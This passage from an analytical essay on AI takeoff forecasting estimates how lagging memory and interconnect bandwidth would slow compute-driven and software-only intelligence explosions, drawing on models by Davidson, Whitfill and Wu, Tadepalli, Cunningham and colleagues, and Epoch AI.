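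When a threefold penalty disappears, the developer immediately regains the 1.4 years it lost. If that happens before takeoff, everything comes earlier. If it happens during takeoff, the developer crosses 12% of the gap without buying more chips, and AI might go from doing 50% of cognitive tasks to doing 60%. Peak FLOP/$ would not change, so a forecaster watching only that trend would get no warning.

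### How large a lag is plausible

Halving the growth of usable FLOP/$ slows progress by 0.05 OOMs a year. That is in the middle of the range from the earlier calculation, where slow bandwidth slowed it by about 0.03 OOMs a year at Epoch AI's hardware rates and 0.07 at those of Gholami and colleagues. Subtracting 0.03 and 0.07 from Davidson's pace gives takeoffs of 10 and 11.5 years, respectively. A complete stop in usable hardware progress would be a larger slowdown than either set of historical rates implies.

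The loss might be even smaller, because Davidson's initial growth rate for hardware is cautious. He expects FLOP/$ to grow about 23% a year, while memory bandwidth per chip has grown 17% a year in Epoch AI's data and 24% in Gholami and colleagues' data. Bandwidth per dollar has probably grown about as fast as bandwidth per chip, since Epoch AI found that FLOP/$ and FLOP/s per chip grew at nearly the same rate. So if all the work in a takeoff were limited by bandwidth, and bandwidth per dollar kept growing at its historical rate, crossing the gap would still take only nine to ten years.

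This comfort applies only while hardware improves at an ordinary pace. In Davidson's simulation, AI makes it improve much faster.

### What changes when AI helps with the research

A bandwidth lag also weakens the FTM's feedback loop between AI research and cheaper FLOP. If training is bandwidth-bound, a chip with more FLOP/s but the same bandwidth doesn't speed up the next run, so only research that improves memory and interconnect contributes to the loop.

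To estimate the size of the effect, suppose AI's share of research tasks rises evenly from 20% to 100% across the gap, and research speeds up as people concentrate on the remaining tasks. When AI can do 60% of tasks, people have half as many left as at the start, so software and hardware both improve twice as fast. This is the lower of Davidson's two estimates of the boost. Suppose also that spending keeps growing at 22%, the rising share of chips adds its one OOM evenly across the gap, and ideas don't get harder to find.

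| Case | Years without AI's help | Years with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth keeps pace | 9.1 | 5.1 |
| Usable FLOP/$ grows half as fast | 10.7 | 6.1 |
| Usable FLOP/$ stops growing | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Developers cannot pool more chips | 12.1 | 6.7 |

The first row is close to the five years that Davidson's simulation gives at his best-guess values, partly because the simulation's stronger boosts and diminishing returns happen to offset each other.

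When AI speeds up research, a bandwidth lag adds fewer years to takeoff but lengthens it by a slightly larger percentage. Halving hardware growth lengthens takeoff by 18% without AI's help and 20% with it, while stopping hardware growth lengthens it by 43% without AI's help and 52% with it. The percentages are larger with AI's help because, in this calculation, AI speeds up software and hardware research but not spending, so slower hardware growth leaves less for AI to accelerate.

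Suddenly removing a threefold penalty saves 1.4 years if it happens at the start of this faster takeoff and about nine months if it happens halfway through.

The gap would also grow faster near full automation. In the last year before full automation in Davidson's median simulation, FLOP/$ doubles every 0.3 years, or about tenfold over the year. If bandwidth per dollar doubled half as often, it would rise 3.2-fold, leaving a 3.2-fold gap after one year. At the historical rates Epoch AI reports, a gap of that size took almost nine years to open.

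Two things would limit the effect of lagging bandwidth. Davidson assumes that a better chip design takes about a year to reach the market, so many of these late gains would come too late to affect takeoff, whichever component they improved. AI researchers could also work on memory and links once those became the obvious constraint, although building new memory factories would take them longer than producing new designs.

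Bandwidth also affects software research, because it limits how many AI researchers and experiments a developer can run. Research is already moving towards inference, which memory limits. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

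### Why software-only takeoff depends on the level of bandwidth

A software intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster while the number of chips and human researchers stays the same. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe it with two equations:

yearly improvement in algorithms = θ × A^φ × F(research compute, research labour)^λ

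research labour = people + A × inference compute ÷ c

A is the quality of the algorithms, and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. Better algorithms let the same chips run more researchers. F combines researchers with the compute for their experiments. The exponent φ describes whether earlier progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find, λ is the penalty for doing research in parallel, and θ is a constant.

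Suppose slow memory and links cut useful compute to a third for both experiments and inference. Once AIs do nearly all the research, F also falls to a third. If λ is 0.7, research runs at 46% of its original speed and the whole process takes 2.2 times as long, so an explosion that would have taken six months takes 13. But the penalty doesn't change the exponents, which determine whether progress accelerates. So a constant penalty, which only delayed the compute-driven takeoff, lengthens a software-driven one but doesn't prevent it.

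*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) holds compute fixed on the grounds that new hardware is unlikely to become part of the loop over such short periods. Its equations therefore do not include how fast new chips improve.

Forecasters unintentionally include some of the bandwidth penalty when they estimate the speed of software progress from past research, because that research ran on real chips that spent time waiting for data. They miss the penalty when they calculate the number of AI researchers by dividing peak FLOP/s by the compute each one needs.

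The argument has two exceptions. Algorithms may reduce arithmetic without reducing data movement, and they may need larger training runs to be useful.

### Saving FLOP without saving bytes

Cunningham and colleagues show how an acceleration can turn into a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training a model requires two processes whose costs add up, and AI can improve only one. Progress is fast until the other process accounts for nearly all the cost, then stalls.

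Arithmetic and data movement could be such a pair. If each takes half of a job's time, with no overlap, and AI makes the arithmetic 100 times more efficient without reducing the bytes the chip moves, the job runs only about twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues don't discuss bandwidth in this context, but their argument suggests a reason for optimism. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and engineers can check a program that moves fewer bytes by timing it. Some of these gains are limited, though, and in their example a program that runs at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed.

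Tadepalli's estimates show how much a small shortfall could matter. In his model, AI improves research by doing a larger share of the tasks (capability) and by doing more research per unit of inference compute (efficiency). The slower of the two limits progress, because abundant AI labour can't make up for tasks that only people can do, and spreading the same chips over more tasks adds no labour. Progress accelerates only if each doubling of cumulative research, adjusted for duplicated effort, more than doubles both capability and efficiency.

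He estimates returns of 3.45 doublings for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The efficiency figure comes from published studies of algorithmic progress, which mainly measure how much compute a model needs in training. If data movement set the speed of AI researchers, and progress reduced the bytes they must move only 90% as fast, in doublings, as it reduced FLOP, the efficiency returns would be 0.96. Both the efficiency estimate and the forecast would then be below the threshold.

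Efficiency returns could instead be higher than 1.07 if memory traffic fell faster than FLOP, and engineers have reduced some kinds of memory traffic very quickly. The uncertainty in the estimate is also much wider than this correction. An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, ranging from none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress to 85% of those with the fastest. He calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and knowing everything else in his model would resolve 24%. Studies that measured tokens per second on real chips, as well as FLOP, would help estimate the correction and reduce the uncertainty.

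### The debate over compute bottlenecks

Sceptics of a software explosion argue that AI research needs compute for experiments, so with a fixed number of chips, extra researchers eventually have nothing to test their ideas on. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, expresses this with the CES function he used in the FTM. Its parameter ρ describes how well labour replaces compute. If ρ is zero, extra labour can always speed up research. If ρ is negative, progress has a maximum speed however many researchers there are, and more negative values lower that maximum.

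Epoch AI suggested a ρ of −0.4, based on American manufacturing. If research relies equally on labour and compute, that value caps the speed of software progress at about six times today's. The cap rises to 32 times at −0.2 and about 1,000 times at −0.1. Economists' estimates of ρ in other fields range from −1.2 to −0.15.

Forethought replies that these estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital barely doubled, whereas an explosion would multiply labour many thousands of times. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, so the number of experiments would not stay fixed. A cap below ten seems implausible to Davidson, given how much unlimited cognitive labour could do to design better experiments, stop failed ones early and optimise every part of the system.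 He thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, a range in which bottlenecks matter little until research labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. He puts the chance of an explosion at 10–40%, where an explosion means that effective training compute grows by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year with no new hardware.

Neither side separates bandwidth from compute, but the value of ρ determines where a bandwidth shortage would slow progress most. The table applies the same CES function to a developer whose research labour has grown 1,000-fold. It shows the speed of progress relative to today with no penalty, if slow memory removes three quarters of the AI researchers, and if slow links halve the useful compute for experiments.

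| ρ | No penalty | Three quarters of AI researchers lost | Half of experimental compute lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 16 | 22 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 |

If labour can easily replace compute, losing AI researchers slows progress more, so the memory bandwidth of the chips that run them matters most. If not, the developer has more AI researchers than it can use, and the chips and links that carry experiments matter most. Today's speed of progress already reflects the penalty that current links impose on experiments, so only an additional penalty belongs in the last column. Larger experiments could add to that penalty because they spread over more servers.

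Algorithmic progress may well require bigger experiments. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Forethought responds to arguments of this kind by pointing out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

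### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour replaces compute, using the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company buys much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the two are good substitutes. They express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ, and a σ above one corresponds to a ρ above zero.

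Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make an explosion plausible. When they instead counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, the estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ near zero means that extra researchers are almost useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require φ to be greater than one, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could cause one with no AI at all. They consider this fairly implausible.

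The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are 27 observations, and the authors had the ratio of research compute to training compute for only one company in one year, so they assumed it was always one third.

Correcting for bandwidth would not settle the question either. Whitfill and Wu measure the price of compute in FLOP per dollar, so if chips became less able to use their arithmetic capacity, the price of useful compute fell less than measured. If the true fall relative to wages was 80% as large in orders of magnitude, companies responded just as strongly to a smaller price change. The baseline estimate would then rise from 2.58 to about 3.2, while the other would stay close to zero.

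Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, avoid choosing a formula for how labour and compute combine. They multiply three quantities:

1. The return to research, which is how much faster algorithms improve than research effort grows. They estimate about 1.
2. The rise in research effort from a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.
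3. The rise in that index from better algorithms, about 6.5 points for each unit of growth in the logarithm of efficiency.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds one, which requires each index point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold boost from AI after the index had risen 16 points, or about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the gain per point even further below 15%, but they also think that gain has been rising.

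Their formulas imply a second test, because the middle quantity equals inference's share of research spending multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which describes how far a better model substitutes for more copies. Even at 0.3, inference would have to take at least half of research spending for the quantity to reach 15%. They found no public data on that share and warn that the range comes from old studies.

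In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two economists list shortages of experimental, inference and training compute among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. They write that the evidence for any of these reasons is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The note does not necessarily represent METR's view.

Other recent work differs mainly in which inputs it allows to grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) lets higher economic output pay for more research. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent it if automation advances fast enough. Growth then depends again on what a dollar buys, so a bandwidth lag would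 slow it, as in Davidson's original model. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds compute constant and finds that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as recent progress, and possibly more than ten times, but not 30 times without a major change in how AI works.

Epoch AI has raised a different obstacle, which is that research can only be divided so well among workers. This would make bandwidth more important, because developers would need faster copies instead of more copies, and running copies faster leaves more of the chips' arithmetic capacity idle. It is hard to tell from existing evidence whether research will hit this limit. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

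### Algorithms that need bigger training runs

Hardware growth could also affect a software takeoff through the size of training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but 1.5-fold at small scale. If better algorithms are useful only at scale, a developer with a fixed stock of chips can't keep benefiting from them.

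An extreme version of this in their appendix replaces the usual product of algorithms and training compute with

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² however good the algorithms become. If slow links reduced the useful compute in the largest run to a third, that ceiling would fall to a ninth. A software takeoff could then continue only as fast as developers enlarged their training runs, and so it would depend on pooling chips and on the growth of bandwidth, like the takeoff in Davidson's model.

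The appendix also gives a reason to doubt this. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because companies kept buying more compute, which made such algorithms worth looking for. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit the chips they have.

### How much depends on the choice of model

In Cotra's budget and Davidson's simple calculation, a constant penalty changes only the predicted date, because neither includes AI doing research on the penalised chips. In the full FTM, AI researchers and experiments use the same chips as everything else, so a constant penalty would also slow software research and lengthen takeoff somewhat.

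*GATE* would respond differently because its planner chooses how much to invest. If usable hardware improved more slowly, the planner could recover some of the loss by moving money from hardware research to software research. But *GATE* lets every chip join one training run, so a limit on pooling chips would remove far more than the one order of magnitude it removes from Davidson's calculation.

The effect of bandwidth falling behind depends on how easily arithmetic can substitute for it. Suppose bandwidth starts at 20% of the cost, then FLOP/$ rises tenfold while bandwidth per dollar rises 3.2-fold, as in the last year of the fast takeoff above. Hardware also contributes almost a tenfold gain over the nine years of the slow takeoff, so the last column applies the same ratios to that case, without AI's help.

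| How engineers respond | Gain in usable compute per dollar | Slow takeoff, years |
|---|---|---|
| They keep the same chip design, and all work is bandwidth-bound | 3.2x | 10.7 |
| They rebalance chips towards bandwidth | 7.0x | 9.5 |
| They also replace some data movement with extra arithmetic | 7.9x | 9.4 |
| Bandwidth never limits the work | 10x | 9.1 |

The second most optimistic case assumes that a 1% increase in arithmetic makes up for a 4% shortfall in bandwidth, however large the shortfall. Recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them and speculative decoding both use extra arithmetic to reduce the need for bandwidth. The assumption probably fails for large shortfalls, because any algorithm has to move some data.

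Over nine years, chip designers have time to rebalance compute and bandwidth, and the lag adds a few months. The last year of a fast takeoff is too short for this, because a new design takes about a year to reach the market. Developers would have to rely on software to make better use of their existing chips, and the outcome would be closer to the first row unless AI researchers found ways to reduce data movement as fast as they reduced arithmetic.
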